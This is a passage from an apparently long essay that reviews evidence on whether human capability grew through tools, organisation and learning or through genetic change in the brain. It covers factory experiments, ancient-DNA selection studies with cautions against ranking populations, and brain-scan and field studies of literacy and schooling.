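The best experimental evidence on organisation in working firms comes from *Does Management Matter?* (2013), by Nicholas Bloom and four co-authors. They studied 20 plants belonging to 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant. At 14 plants, chosen at random, they stayed four more months to help managers adopt better practices from a list of 38, such as recording machine breakdowns, analysing defects daily and tracking yarn stocks. The other six plants got only the diagnosis.

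Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year compared with the control plants. The gain came from fewer defects, smaller stocks and more efficient production. Because the researchers assigned the help at random, we can credit the gain to the new practices more confidently than if they had compared well-run firms with badly run ones. But twenty plants is a small sample, and the consultants also taught the managers, so the experiment changed methods and training together.

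Bloom and three of the original co-authors returned about nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms. Managers often said practices were dropped because a key manager had left or directors lacked time. Even a method written into a factory's routines may therefore depend on particular people to keep it going.

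The firms also show why an owner might not want all the capability an organisation can offer. Owners relied on relatives to run their plants because they worried that outside managers would steal from them. The number of male relatives available predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did. The firms could have grown faster if owners had delegated to outside managers, but a manager with different goals might have used that authority against the owner.

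### A navigation team and its instruments

Factories combine so many activities that it is hard to see how organisation and tools work together step by step. This is easier to follow on the bridge of a US Navy ship, which the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described in *Cognition in the Wild* (1995).

Near land, the team fixes the ship's position every few minutes. Two sailors on opposite sides of the ship point telescopic sights at landmarks and read the bearings. They report these by telephone to a third, who writes them in a log. A fourth draws each bearing as a line on a chart, and the ship should be where the lines cross. Because the team finds the position by drawing, no one has to solve the geometry in their head.

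Taking position fixes three minutes apart also makes the ship's speed easier to calculate. A nautical mile is about 2,000 yards, so a ship moving at one knot covers about 100 yards in three minutes. If the ship has moved 1,500 yards between fixes, the team can drop the last two zeros to get its speed of 15 knots.

Hutchins was aboard when the ship lost power and its gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour. Until then, the sights had shown bearings relative to true north. The team now had to calculate each one from four numbers:

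true bearing = ship's compass heading + correction for the ship's own magnetism + correction for the Earth's magnetism + bearing relative to the ship

Working out three bearings separately takes nine additions. But three of the four numbers in each sum are the same for every landmark, so a team that adds those once needs only five additions. The sailors gradually settled into a division of labour that used this shortcut. Nobody had planned it, and it emerged as each sailor adjusted to what the others were doing.

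This was an observation of one team, so we can't tell from it how much the charts or the division of labour added. It does show that a team can find a better way to work without anyone first understanding all of it, much as the students did with the wheel.

### From short experiments to centuries

The wheel became about 18 per cent faster and the Indian plants 17 per cent more productive. World output per person has grown about fifteenfold since 1820, which would take about 17 successive gains of 17 per cent. The experiments show that tools and organisation can produce one such gain, but not that people can keep finding more for two hundred years. The wheel was close to its maximum speed after five students had worked on it, and the plants lost half their new practices within a decade.

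Experiments also start with people whom modern societies have already shaped. The French students could read, use a computer and interpret a numerical score before the experiment began. A tool may add something quite different for them than it would have for someone who grew up ten thousand years ago, even if both had inherited the same brain. And since the participants in each experiment came from the same period, we cannot learn from the results whether the inherited brain has changed over the centuries.

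The goals in these experiments also had little chance to change. The researchers told the students to make a fast wheel and paid them by its speed, and the factory owners presumably wanted profitable plants both before and after the consultants arrived. Over several generations, schools, firms and governments help to raise the people who will later run them, and those people may want different things from the founders. An experiment that lasts an afternoon, or even nine years, gives almost no evidence about such changes in goals.

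## Whether the inherited brain stayed the same, from ancient DNA and skulls

Many biologists long assumed that people today inherit much the same brain as people did before farming. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould held that humans had built all of civilisation with the body and brain they had forty or fifty thousand years ago. Zimmer (2026) recalls in the New York Times that biologists thought a few hundred generations was too short a time for evolution to do much, and that culture must have overwhelmed biology by now anyway. The human precedent depends on something like this view, because a better inherited brain would be a rival explanation for the growth of capability.

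In 2007, the anthropologist John Hawks and four co-authors challenged it. They searched the DNA of living people of European, African and East Asian ancestry for variants that were less than 40,000 years old but had spread too quickly for chance to be a likely explanation, and found hundreds. They concluded that evolution had accelerated, and Hawks explains why in *How human evolution has been speeding up*. If selection had been this common for 100,000 years, hundreds of variants would have spread to everyone by now. Each would have carried neighbouring DNA with it, leaving a long stretch of the genome with little variation. Such stretches are very rare, so the rapid selection must have started recently.

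They proposed two causes. Farming and migration exposed people to new foods, diseases and climates. The population also grew more than a hundredfold, which gave useful mutations many more chances to appear.

Two of the co-authors, Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, argued in their 2009 book *The 10,000 Year Explosion* that farming and civilisation had also changed people's temperament and mental abilities. The genetic evidence for this was much weaker, because the best-understood variants under selection affected traits such as skin colour, immunity and the digestion of milk.

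### Two genes that seemed to be evidence

In 2005, two papers from Bruce Lahn's laboratory at the University of Chicago seemed to offer evidence of recent evolution in microcephalin and ASPM, two genes that the brain needs to grow normally. A child who inherits two broken copies of either gene has a brain far smaller than usual. The laboratory estimated that one version of microcephalin had appeared about 37,000 years ago and now made up about 70 per cent of copies worldwide. It estimated that one version of ASPM was only about 5,800 years old, with a range of 500 to 14,100 years. Both versions had apparently spread too fast for chance to explain, which suggested, but did not show, that they made brains bigger or better.

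Later studies found no sign that the two variants affected brain size or intelligence. In 2006, Roger Woods and colleagues scanned the brains of about 120 people and found no link between either variant and brain volume. In 2007, Nitzan Mekel-Bobrov, who had led the ASPM study, and colleagues compared the variants with the intelligence-test scores of 2,393 people and found no meaningful association. Other geneticists doubted that selection had acted on ASPM, because a variant can also become common by chance when a small group expands into new territory.

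Even if the selection was real, it didn't show that brains had changed. A broken gene can disrupt brain development, but it doesn't follow that slightly different working versions of that gene produce different brains. Genes also often do several jobs in the body, so selection on a "brain gene" may have nothing to do with the brain.

### Testing for selection in 15,836 ancient people

Ancient DNA lets researchers follow a genetic variant through time instead of inferring its history from living people. But migration makes changes in how common a variant was hard to interpret. Farmers from the Near East moved into Europe and mixed with the hunter-gatherers there, and herders from the steppe followed in the Bronze Age. If a variant was more common among the newcomers, it became more common in Europe even if it gave no advantage.

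The largest attempt to separate selection from migration appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. Akbari, Perry and colleagues, in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, with new data for 10,016 of them. They added 6,438 modern people and fitted this equation to each of 9.7 million variants:

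ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + s·t + g

Here p is how common the variant was in the population a person lived in, t is when the person lived, and α is a constant. The term g accounts for ancestry, using the person's genetic similarity to everyone else in the sample. The selection coefficient s measures any steady trend over time that ancestry doesn't explain. A variant counts as selected only if including the date improves on the prediction from ancestry alone.

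Leaving aside a group of immune genes, half the variants that passed the test had a selection coefficient (s) of at least 0.86 per cent in absolute value. Under the equation, selection that strong would take a variant from 10 per cent of the population to about 33 per cent in ten thousand years.

The raw test gave too many strong results, so Akbari and colleagues needed a stricter threshold. They reasoned that variants under selection should affect the body more often than random ones. As they raised the threshold, the share of passing variants linked to some trait in living people rose, then levelled off at about five times the normal rate. They set the threshold where the share levelled off, because if many false positives had remained, raising it further would have removed more of them and the share would have kept rising.

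A total of 479 places in the genome passed, compared with 21 in the most successful earlier study. The team estimates that there are at least 3,800 roughly independent cases of selection. Even so, steady selection accounts for only about 2 per cent of the changes in variant frequency, and migration, chance and shifting selection account for the rest.

The results also cast doubt on some earlier claims, since only 18 of the 38 places that previous studies had identified outside the immune region passed the new test. Hawks points out that the method assumes constant selection, so it can miss variants that became more common and later declined. One variant that raises the risk of tuberculosis, for example, became more common until about 3,000 years ago and has declined since.

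The variants that passed were especially likely to affect immunity and inflammation, but no more likely than other variants to affect mental or neurological traits. If selection changed the inherited brain, it must have done so mostly through many small changes that are hard to detect individually.

### What polygenic scores found

Researchers look for such changes with a polygenic score, a sum over many genetic variants, weighted by their measured association with a trait in people living today:

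score = w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + w₃G₃ + …

G is the number of copies of a variant that a person carries (0, 1 or 2), and w is its weight. Researchers estimate the weights by comparing the DNA of many people with a measured trait, such as their scores on an intelligence test. A variant gets a small positive weight if people who carry it score slightly higher on average. Each weight measures an association, and the variant may or may not cause the difference in scores.

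Akbari and colleagues calculated scores for the ancient people and tested each trait in three ways. They first measured how far the average score changed over ten thousand years beyond what ancestry predicted, in standard deviations of the score among modern people. They then repeated the test using only the direction of each variant's effect, in case the effect sizes were unreliable for ancient populations. Finally, they checked whether variants across the genome that raise a trait today also tended to spread in the past.

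| Trait in living people | Change in score over 10,000 years | Change using directions only | Correlation between effect and selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence-test performance | +0.74 | +0.70 | 0.13 |
| Household income | +1.12 | +1.20 | 0.22 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 | +0.57 | 0.15 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 | −0.79 | −0.18 |

All twelve results in the table were statistically significant after correction for the 563 sets of trait data that the team tested. The 0.74 is uncertain by about 0.12 either way. The changes are spread across many places in the genome, and the team had to remove between 449 and 1,056 of them before the signals for intelligence, income and schooling disappeared. Most of the rise in these three scores happened before about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then is close to zero. None of the three tests found a signal for brain volume.

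### How ancestry can mislead a score

Polygenic scores have led researchers to a false conclusion about human evolution before. The Infinitesimal's *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*, by the geneticist Sasha Gusev, describes how researchers came to believe that selection had made northern Europeans taller than southern Europeans. If northerners were taller only because of their environment, any variant that happened to be more common in the north would still appear to increase height. These errors are small but all in the same direction, so a score that adds up thousands of variants can show a large genetic difference that doesn't exist. Two studies in 2019 showed that such errors could explain all or nearly all of the supposed selection.

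Akbari and colleagues used height to check their method. The height score appeared to change enormously over time, but the change was no longer significant after they corrected for ancestry.

They also repeated some tests with weights from East Asian studies. A variant that happens to be more common in northern Europe has no particular reason to be more common among, say, better-educated people in East Asia, so errors from European ancestry should not carry over. The rise for years of schooling held up in all three tests.

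A further check used weights from family studies. Comparing siblings removes most differences in ancestry and upbringing, because they share parents and chance decides which of the parents' variants each inherits. The genetic score for schooling again rose in all three tests, but the evidence was weak (P values between 0.016 and 0.029). Because the team checked 34 traits this way, the result is suggestive at best. Both checks concerned schooling, for which more data exist. Intelligence-test performance has had no equally direct check.

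Critics have mostly accepted the evidence about single variants but questioned the conclusions about complex traits. According to Infobae's *La evolución humana se aceleró en los últimos 10.000 años* (2026), the evolutionary geneticist Iain Mathieson objected that those conclusions rely on studies that pick up differences in living people's environments. Arbel Harpak, also an evolutionary geneticist, warned that some changes in ancestry can still look like selection, and told *Nature* that the study should be treated as a source of data and hypotheses for further work.

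Gusev's essay quantifies these concerns. In a large family study from 2024, more than 60 per cent of the apparent genetic effect on cognitive performance in ordinary studies did not match the effect found within families, compared with about 10 per cent for height. A 2025 study found that errors in the weights for education follow the difference between northern and southern Europe and also appear in ancient DNA. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) is more favourable. It tested a new score on more than 5,000 pairs of siblings and found that the score kept about 88 per cent of its predictive strength. The 2024 and 2026 results measure different things, since the 2024 study compares the weights themselves and the 2026 study compares the predictions of a finished score. A score can predict reasonably well between siblings and still give wrong results when researchers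 compare averages across populations or periods.

Because of the East Asian check, I find it hard to dismiss the schooling result as an error caused by ancestry. It is much less clear what selection acted on. Schooling and household income did not exist for most of the period, and nobody could have taken an intelligence test. Akbari and colleagues tried to separate selection on the mental skills that help people stay in school from selection on other influences, such as personality, but found no significant difference between the two signals. The variants behind the rise also overlap heavily with those that lower body fat and other risk factors for diabetes, so selection could have acted on metabolism and changed the intelligence score as a side effect.

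### Why the trend does not rank populations

The rise of 0.74 is a trend over time in one region, measured after removing differences between ancestral groups as far as possible. It gives no basis for ranking living populations or the ancient groups that mixed to form them. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on the website Anthropology.net, recounts that nine days after an early version of the study appeared, a magazine writer claimed that hunter-gatherers had been much "duller" than farmers. The essay argues that geneticists' methods of correcting for ancestry undermine such claims.

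Gusev demonstrated the problem by calculating scores for cognitive performance in five broad groups of living people. The European group had the highest average when he used weights from an ordinary study, but the African group ranked first by a wide margin when he used weights from the family study. Changing one setting in the calculation altered the order again. He concluded that the averages cannot be interpreted, whichever group ranks first.

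The rest of the world lacks comparable evidence. Hawks describes a 2026 preprint that applied the same method to about 1,800 ancient genomes from East Asia. It found 40 variants under selection and a similar overall pattern. Africa will be harder to study because DNA survives poorly in hot climates. But the 2007 work on living people found plenty of recent selection there too, some of it earlier than elsewhere.

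### What a shift of 0.74 could mean

To turn a change in a score into a change in test performance, we need to know how well the score predicts performance. Suppose it explains 10 per cent of the variance between people today. The correlation between score and performance is then the square root of 0.10, or about 0.32, and the predicted change is

0.74 × 0.32 ≈ 0.23 standard deviations

One standard deviation is 15 IQ points, so this comes to about 3.5 points over ten thousand years.

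The true figure could be higher. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* estimates a correlation of about 0.45 between its score and general ability within families, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. With that correlation, the same calculation would give 5 points. Every current score also misses many relevant variants and gives others inaccurate weights. If selection shifted all the relevant variants to a similar degree, the total shift could be a few times as large.

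The estimate could also be lower. It would fall by about half if half of the score's association with performance came from ancestry and upbringing. Many variants in a score have no effect themselves but tend to be inherited alongside one that does. These pairings were often different in ancient populations, so the same variant may have predicted little. And a variant that helps someone concentrate in a classroom today may not have helped a Bronze Age herder. The 3.5 points are a rough indication of scale under modern conditions and can't be used to estimate how clever people were in the past.

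### Whether brains have shrunk

Skulls seem to offer more direct evidence, and some researchers think they show a decline in brain size. In 2021, Jeremy DeSilva and colleagues analysed 985 fossil and modern human skulls and concluded that brains had begun to shrink about 3,000 years ago. They suggested that people no longer needed such large brains once societies could store knowledge in writing and make decisions collectively, and compared this to ant colonies, which also divide up mental work. On this account, tools and institutions would have partly replaced the inherited brain.

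Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski disputed the finding in 2022. They pointed out that more than half of the skulls were from roughly the last hundred years, while only a few were from the centuries around the supposed decline. They reanalysed the data and found no shrinkage over the past 30,000 years. DeSilva's team replied that brains had become smaller and that only the timing and cause were in doubt. I don't think the data can support a date as precise as 3,000 years ago, because the skulls from that period are so few and come from places as far apart as England and China.

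Even a real decline in skull size might not be genetic, since childhood nutrition and illness also affect skull growth. The genetic score for brain volume shows no trend, which is some evidence against genetic shrinkage, though that score has the same weaknesses as the others.

Brain size also predicts ability only weakly. Across brain-scan studies, the correlation between brain volume and test performance is only about 0.24. If brains had shrunk by a tenth, which is about one standard deviation, and the same correlation applied, we would expect a loss of 0.24 standard deviations, or 3.6 IQ points. That is about as large as the gain in the polygenic illustration.

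### The recent decline in Iceland

The direction of selection may also have changed. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues studied 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. They found that people with higher polygenic scores for education had fewer children, and that the average score had fallen by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

The Icelandic decline is tiny over a lifetime but fast for evolution. Akbari and colleagues found that the schooling score rose by 0.63 over ten thousand years, and a decline at the Icelandic rate would cancel that rise in about 630 years. The two studies built their scores differently, so the comparison is approximate.

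Gusev doubts that studies linking such scores to family size have detected selection. The scores may partly reflect social background, which affects how many children people have. In the 2024 family data he cites, variants linked to education showed no clear relationship with the number of children. Variants linked to cognitive performance were associated with having slightly more children, although that estimate depends on several assumptions. People spent far more time in education as the twentieth century went on, so social changes easily outweighed any effect of the variants.

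### Size and timing compared with the growth of capability

Selection did not stop when farming began, so we cannot assume that the inherited brain stayed exactly the same. But the precedent requires only that genetic change contributed little to the growth in capability.

There is strong evidence that the inherited brain has stayed the same in recent centuries. The rise in the genetic score for intelligence had largely ended by about 2,000 years ago, long before the fifteenfold rise in output per person since 1820. In many countries, average intelligence test scores have risen by several points within a generation, too fast for genetic change to be the cause.

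The earlier period is less certain, because the score was rising while people developed farming, cities and writing. A small shift in the average can matter more if exceptional people produce most of the important ideas. In a population with an average IQ of 100, about 1.3 people in a thousand score above 145. If the average rises by 3.5 points, that number roughly doubles, to 2.8. But over the same eight thousand years, world population grew from a few million to more than 200 million. If Kremer is right that more people produce more ideas, population growth would have mattered far more than a doubling of the share of exceptional people.

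Technology and inherited biology also affected each other. Variants that let adults digest milk spread only where people kept dairy animals, so a change in technology altered the inherited body. Hawks argues that much recent selection took place in environments people had made, and that the people with the most descendants today were often those willing to live in larger groups and accept the costs. If he is right, tools and institutions can slowly change the inherited design of the people who use them, perhaps including dispositions that affect what they want. That would take many generations, while learning can change a brain within one lifetime.

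## Brain scans of people who can and cannot read

Reading is a good test of how far learning can change a brain. Writing is an external tool, but nobody can use it without months or years of training. In *The reading brain*, Ghuman, Fiez and Boring (2026) conclude that evolution is unlikely to have prepared a brain system for it, because writing was invented about 5,000 years ago and literacy became widespread only in the past few hundred years.

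A gene for reading could have spread only where reading helped people raise more children, and most readers today have ancestors only a few generations back who could not read. So if readers have a brain area that responds specially to writing and non-readers lack it, learning must have produced that response. The age of writing alone does not rule out a genetic explanation, since the gene variants that let adults digest milk also spread within a few thousand years.

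In people who can read, a small strip on the underside of the left half of the brain, towards the back, responds to written words. Researchers call it the visual word form area. *The unique role of the visual word form area in reading* (Dehaene and Cohen, 2011) reports that the area's position varies by only a few millimetres between people, whether they read an alphabet, Japanese syllable signs or Chinese characters. In readers of English or French, the area treats "RAGE" and "rage" as the same word, although several of the letters look quite different. The match between capital and small letters is a convention of the alphabet, so readers must have learned it rather than inherited it.

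### What functional MRI measures

Most of the evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen instead of nerve signals. When neurons in one part of the brain are more active, nearby vessels supply more oxygen-rich blood than the neurons use. Oxygen slightly alters the magnetic properties of blood, which the scanner detects. The scanner divides the brain into blocks about three millimetres wide, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons. The change in blood oxygen takes several seconds to build up. Researchers compare two conditions, such as looking at words and resting. If the signal in a region is higher for words, they say the region responds to words.

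Comparisons of brain scans can mislead. Dehaene and Cohen warn that words and faces may activate different neurons within the same block of a scan. A stronger signal can also mean only that someone took longer over a hard word.

Surgery and electrical stimulation can establish that a region is necessary for reading, which fMRI cannot do. Dehaene and Cohen describe a patient who could read only letter by letter after surgeons removed a tiny piece of tissue near the visual word form area. In *Intracerebral Electrical Stimulation of the Left Occipito-Temporal Cortex Induces Pure Alexia* (2025), Marchive, Angelini and colleagues report that applying a current directly to this part of the brain stopped a patient from reading.

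### Comparing readers with non-readers

Most early scanning studies of illiteracy compared people who had gone to school with people who had not, so they could not separate the effect of reading from the effects of everything else children learn at school. Dehaene, Pegado and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, added people who never went to school but learned to read as adults. They scanned 63 Portuguese and Brazilian adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. Eleven of the childhood readers came from a similar social background to those who could not read.

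The participants read and heard short sentences. They also looked at faces, houses, tools, strings of letters and checkerboards while watching for a star to appear. Spoken instructions produced similar activity in every group, so the illiterate participants apparently understood the task and were paying attention.

The better people could read, the more strongly their visual word form area responded to letters. Reading performance accounted for nearly half of the variation in this response between people. Most of the increase appeared between people who could not read and those who had learned as adults, and greater fluency added little. Even someone who starts late seems to need only a modest level of reading to develop most of the response.

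The differences went beyond this area. In the primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, better readers responded more strongly to horizontal checkerboards but not to vertical ones, which fits years of practice with horizontal lines of text. In the planum temporale, a region that processes speech sounds, readers responded about twice as strongly to spoken sentences as non-readers did. Learning an alphabet teaches people to split words into separate sounds, which could explain the difference. Readers also activated the visual word form area when deciding whether something they heard was a real word, perhaps because they called up its spelling.

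Dehaene and colleagues also looked for a downside to learning to read. The visual word form area responds to faces as well as writing, and its response to faces was somewhat weaker in better readers. Across all 63 people, this trend could have been chance (P = 0.09), but it was much clearer when they compared the ten illiterate people with the eleven readers from similar backgrounds (P = 0.003). The spot that responded most to faces was no less active in readers. The response was weaker only in the surrounding tissue, and mainly in people who had learned to read as children.

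Some of the other differences between the groups probably had nothing to do with reading. A region on the right side of the brain responded more to faces in the better readers overall, but this pattern followed whether people lived in towns or the countryside. Dehaene and colleagues suggested that familiarity with pictures of faces explained it.

### The recycling hypothesis

Dehaene and Cohen explain the visual word form area as the result of what they call neuronal recycling. They propose that a child who learns to read repurposes part of the visual cortex that evolved to recognise objects and faces, without any genetic change. This part is suited to reading because it handles fine detail at the centre of gaze, responds to the way lines meet and lies close to the language areas. Ghuman and colleagues focus mainly on connections. They argue that the brain already had pathways for naming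 objects and for matching lip movements to sounds, and that reading practice tunes the point where these pathways meet.

Inherited wiring therefore influences where the area forms but does not completely determine its location. If a child suffers damage there, the matching region on the right side of the brain can take over.

The hypothesis also predicts that writing adapted to the brain. The outlines of objects meet in shapes like T, L and Y, and a T often marks where one object hides another. Dehaene and Cohen cite an analysis of the world's scripts that found these junctions in all of them, at about the same frequencies as in natural scenes. Work on monkeys offers some further support. Rajalingham, Kar and colleagues (2020) recorded from hundreds of neurons in macaques while the animals viewed letters and words they had not been trained on. In *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential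 cortical precursor of orthographic processing*, they proposed that part of the monkeys' visual cortex resembles the cortex that human reading builds on.

The visual system normally treats mirror images as equivalent, since a cup is the same cup whichever way its handle points. Readers of the Latin alphabet must unlearn this for letters to tell b from d. Their visual word form area distinguishes a word from its mirror image, but still treats a picture and its mirror image alike.

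Recycling means that reading relies on brain tissue that already did related work, and that the older work loses space as a result. The evidence for the first claim, reuse, is strong. In the 2010 study, the evidence for the second claim, competition, comes mostly from 21 people.

### Teaching adults to read in India

Comparing readers with non-readers also doesn't establish whether learning to read changed the readers' brains, since people whose brains already differed might have been more likely to learn. Skeide, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to read alters cortico-subcortical cross-talk in the visual system of illiterates*, addressed this by scanning people before and after they learned. They recruited adults from two villages near Lucknow in northern India and assigned them alternately to six months of lessons in reading Devanagari, the script of Hindi, or to no lessons.

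The final analysis covered 21 people who took the lessons and nine who did not. On average, the learners went from knowing 10 of the 46 main characters to 34, and from reading fewer than one of 86 test words to seven. The other group did not improve. Nautilus' *Learning to Read in Your 30s Profoundly Transforms the Brain* compares the learners with first-graders, which fairly indicates how much they still had to learn.

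During the scans, participants lay with their eyes closed and did nothing. Skeide and colleagues measured which parts of the brain became more and less active at the same time. After the lessons, activity in the visual cortex was more closely coupled with activity in two structures deep in the brain: the superior colliculus, which helps to direct the eyes, and the pulvinar, which helps to direct attention. Learners whose coupling increased more also tended to learn more letters and words, with correlations of about 0.4.

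Of the study's 51 volunteers, 18 did not complete their scans, and the researchers discarded the data of three more because of head movement. This reduced the group without lessons from 23 people to nine, and the group with lessons from 28 to 21. Those who did not finish were younger than the rest and had scored higher on a reasoning test. The group without lessons had no other training, so the change might come from studying any set of intricate symbols. Nobody looked at words or faces in the scanner, so the results are not evidence for or against competition between the two.

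Many of the same researchers did test for competition in a 2019 study led by Alexis Hervais-Adelman and Falk Huettig. They scanned more than ninety adults in northern India, from people unable to read to skilled readers, while showing them sentences, letters, faces and other pictures (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Learning to read boosts the visual brain*, 2019). Of these adults, 29 who were illiterate took a six-month course, and the team compared them with an untaught group and a literate group (Cosmos, *Learning to read may enhance brains visual responses*).

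The brain areas for faces, houses and tools were no smaller in people who could read than in people who could not, and they were in the same place. In part of the left visual cortex, better readers responded more strongly to faces, tools and checkerboards as well as to writing. Activity for letters and for faces was also more alike in readers than in non-readers, the opposite of what we would expect if writing had taken over areas used for faces.

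Huettig concluded that learning to read is "good for you" because it sharpens visual responses in general. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence from the scans, since a stronger blood signal doesn't necessarily mean better sight. Hervais-Adelman was more careful in Research Matters' *Learning to read has added benefits to the brain, study finds*, saying only that gaining one visual skill does not necessarily harm another.

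### Why the studies disagree about faces

Sample size could explain much of the disagreement. A study comparing groups of 10 and 11 people has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. When a study this small finds a significant difference, it is likely to overestimate the size. The Indian study could detect smaller effects but might still have missed a slight loss.

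The participants' histories also differed. In the 2010 study, the weaker response to faces appeared mainly in people who had learned to read as children, when the visual cortex is easier to reshape. Adults who take a six-month course might never show it. But age at learning cannot fully explain the different results, because the Indian sample included skilled readers, most of whom had presumably learned as children. The Indian participants also came from one rural area, so differences between town and country were less likely to distort the results.

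Studies of children should show any competition as it happens. Dehaene-Lambertz, Monzalvo and Dehaene (2018), in *The emergence of the visual word form*, scanned ten six-year-olds six or seven times each, before and during their first year at school. *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, which later reviewed such work, reports that responses to words emerged in areas that had previously responded most to tools or, in another study, to limbs. If learning to read displaces other responses in childhood, responses to faces may not be the most affected.

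The best design so far is a randomised trial with children of about five, *Reading instruction causes changes in category-selective visual cortex* (Yeatman, McCloy and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave the children 30 hours of lessons over two weeks, in either letters or spoken language. They measured the magnetic fields that active neurons produce, which gives much finer timing than fMRI. The two courses had different effects on how the future visual word form area responded to words compared with cars. But among children who learned letters, those whose response to words rose more also tended to have a larger rise for faces (a correlation of 0.48), whereas competition between words and faces would predict a smaller one.

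Two weeks were too short for the area to develop a clear preference for words, so competition could still come later. Yeatman and colleagues also point to evidence that literate people recognise faces and objects better, which would be odd if reading did serious damage. As of 2026, *Category specificity in holistic processing* still describes the relation between word and face recognition as extensively debated. The scans support, at most, a small, local loss that may depend on the age at which someone learns to read.

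### Newer scans

Recent work mostly adds evidence that training changes the visual word form area, and adds less to the argument about faces. In *Small or absent Visual Word Form Area is a trait of dyslexia*, Mitchell, Yablonski and colleagues (2025) followed dyslexic readers through reading lessons. Their reading improved and the area grew, but differences from typical readers remained.

Newer studies of illiterate adults are harder to interpret. The Optimist Daily's *Today's Solutions* (2026) reports a study led by Mariana Nucci at the University of São Paulo, in which unfamiliar speech sounds activated a region on the right side of the brain in educated adults but not in 15 older adults who were functionally illiterate. The groups differed in years of education as well as in reading, a weakness the 2010 design was meant to avoid. *Neural Connectivity Signatures of Adult Illiteracy on 7T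 Resting-State fMRI* describes weak links between the visual word form area and frontal regions in 20 illiterate Brazilians. Its abstract mentions no literate group, and without one we cannot tell how unusual those links are.

### What kind of change this is

Learning to read changes the brain during a person's lifetime, so it is a clear counterexample to the premise that human minds did not change. Someone who multiplies on paper or follows a written procedure has already spent months or years retuning part of their visual cortex, so writing does not extend the abilities of an otherwise unchanged mind.

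The retuning is narrow, however. Existing tissue starts responding to new shapes, and existing regions coordinate their activity more closely. *Why did humans surpass all other primates?* cites a study that found more grey matter in people who learned to read as adults than in people who never learned, so there may be some structural change too. The inherited brain limits these changes, which is why the visual word form area appears in nearly the same place in readers in Lucknow, Paris and Beijing.

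These experiments measured how people responded to letters, faces and sounds, not what they wanted. A person's final goals could change completely or not at all without affecting the results. Someone can use the same visual word form area to read scripture, a seed catalogue or a political pamphlet. What they read may well change what they care about, but researchers would have to study people's choices and values to find out.

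## Studies of schooling and digital tools

Children who learn to read at school also learn to take tests and to answer questions whose answers the teacher already knows. This makes it hard to separate the effects of reading from those of school in studies of how people think, just as it does in brain-scan studies.

In the early 1930s, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria asked whether people reason differently once their way of life changes. He led two expeditions to Uzbekistan and Kirghizia in Central Asia. The government there was merging private farms into collectives and opening schools in villages where few people could read. Luria's *The Making of Mind* describes interviews with five groups, ranging from women in remote villages who couldn't read, through organisers of collective farms who had taken short courses, to women at a teacher-training school.

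In one task, people saw drawings of a hammer, a saw, a log and a hatchet and had to say which belonged together. Luria expected educated people to leave out the log, because the other three are tools. Rakmat, a thirty-year-old peasant who couldn't read, kept all four because he thought the tools were no use without wood. When the interviewer said another man had left out the log, Rakmat replied that the man probably had plenty of firewood already. People with only a year or two of schooling sorted by category. Given a camel, a sheep, a horse and a wagon, they removed the wagon because the others were animals.

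Another task tested whether people would reason from facts they had only been told. The interviewer said that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. Many people who couldn't read refused to answer. One villager said he had only seen a black bear, and that the question was for someone who had been there. He said he would believe a man of sixty or eighty who had seen a white bear. Educated people immediately answered that the bears were white.

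Luria concluded that new kinds of work, and above all schooling, had changed how people thought. However, the interviews are better evidence that people differed in which questions they thought they could answer than that some were unable to reason. The villager was following a sensible rule, to trust witnesses over a stranger's riddle. Luria also reported that such people reasoned very well about things they knew, and that some drew the right conclusion about cotton in cold, damp England once the interviewer asked them to go only by his words.

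Luria's results also don't identify the cause, because the groups differed in literacy, schooling and work, and Luria expected the pattern he found. Glozman writes in *A reproduction of Luria's expedition to central Asia* that colleagues often urged Luria to repeat the study forty years later, but he saw no point because he thought education must have evened out the differences.

### Reading without school among the Vai

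The Vai, a people of north-western Liberia, have their own script, in which each character stands for a syllable. In the 1970s the script was about 150 years old, and between a fifth and a quarter of Vai men could use it. They learned it from one another, without schools or professional teachers. In *Literacy without Schooling* (1978), Scribner and Cole used this to separate the effects of literacy from those of school. They gave questionnaires and tests to more than 700 Vai adults.

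Some of the tests, like Luria's, involved sorting objects and verbal reasoning. People with more years of school did better, but those who could read the Vai script did not differ significantly from those who couldn't read. This suggests that schooling, or something that goes with it, explains more of Luria's results than literacy does.

Scribner and Cole next tested whether the script made people better at analysing language. Its readers did slightly better on a few tasks, such as explaining what was wrong with an ungrammatical sentence. But scores on the different tasks barely correlated, though they should have if the tasks all drew on one general skill.

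Scribner and Cole found clearer benefits when they observed how the Vai used writing and based their tests on those uses. The Vai used it most often for letters, and a reader might send and receive one to forty a month. A letter writer has to tell an absent person everything they need to know, so the researchers taught people a simple board game and asked them to explain it to someone who had never seen it. People who could read the script gave much more information than those who could not, both in person and in a dictated letter. They also tended to start by saying what kind of game it was, as a proper Vai letter starts by stating its subject.

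Another test drew on a difficulty of reading the script, which has no spaces between words and doesn't mark tone, which can change a word's meaning. Readers say a string of syllables aloud in different ways until the string makes sense. When Scribner and Cole played recordings of sentences broken into separate syllables, advanced readers understood them better than anyone else did, but they had no advantage when the pauses fell between words.

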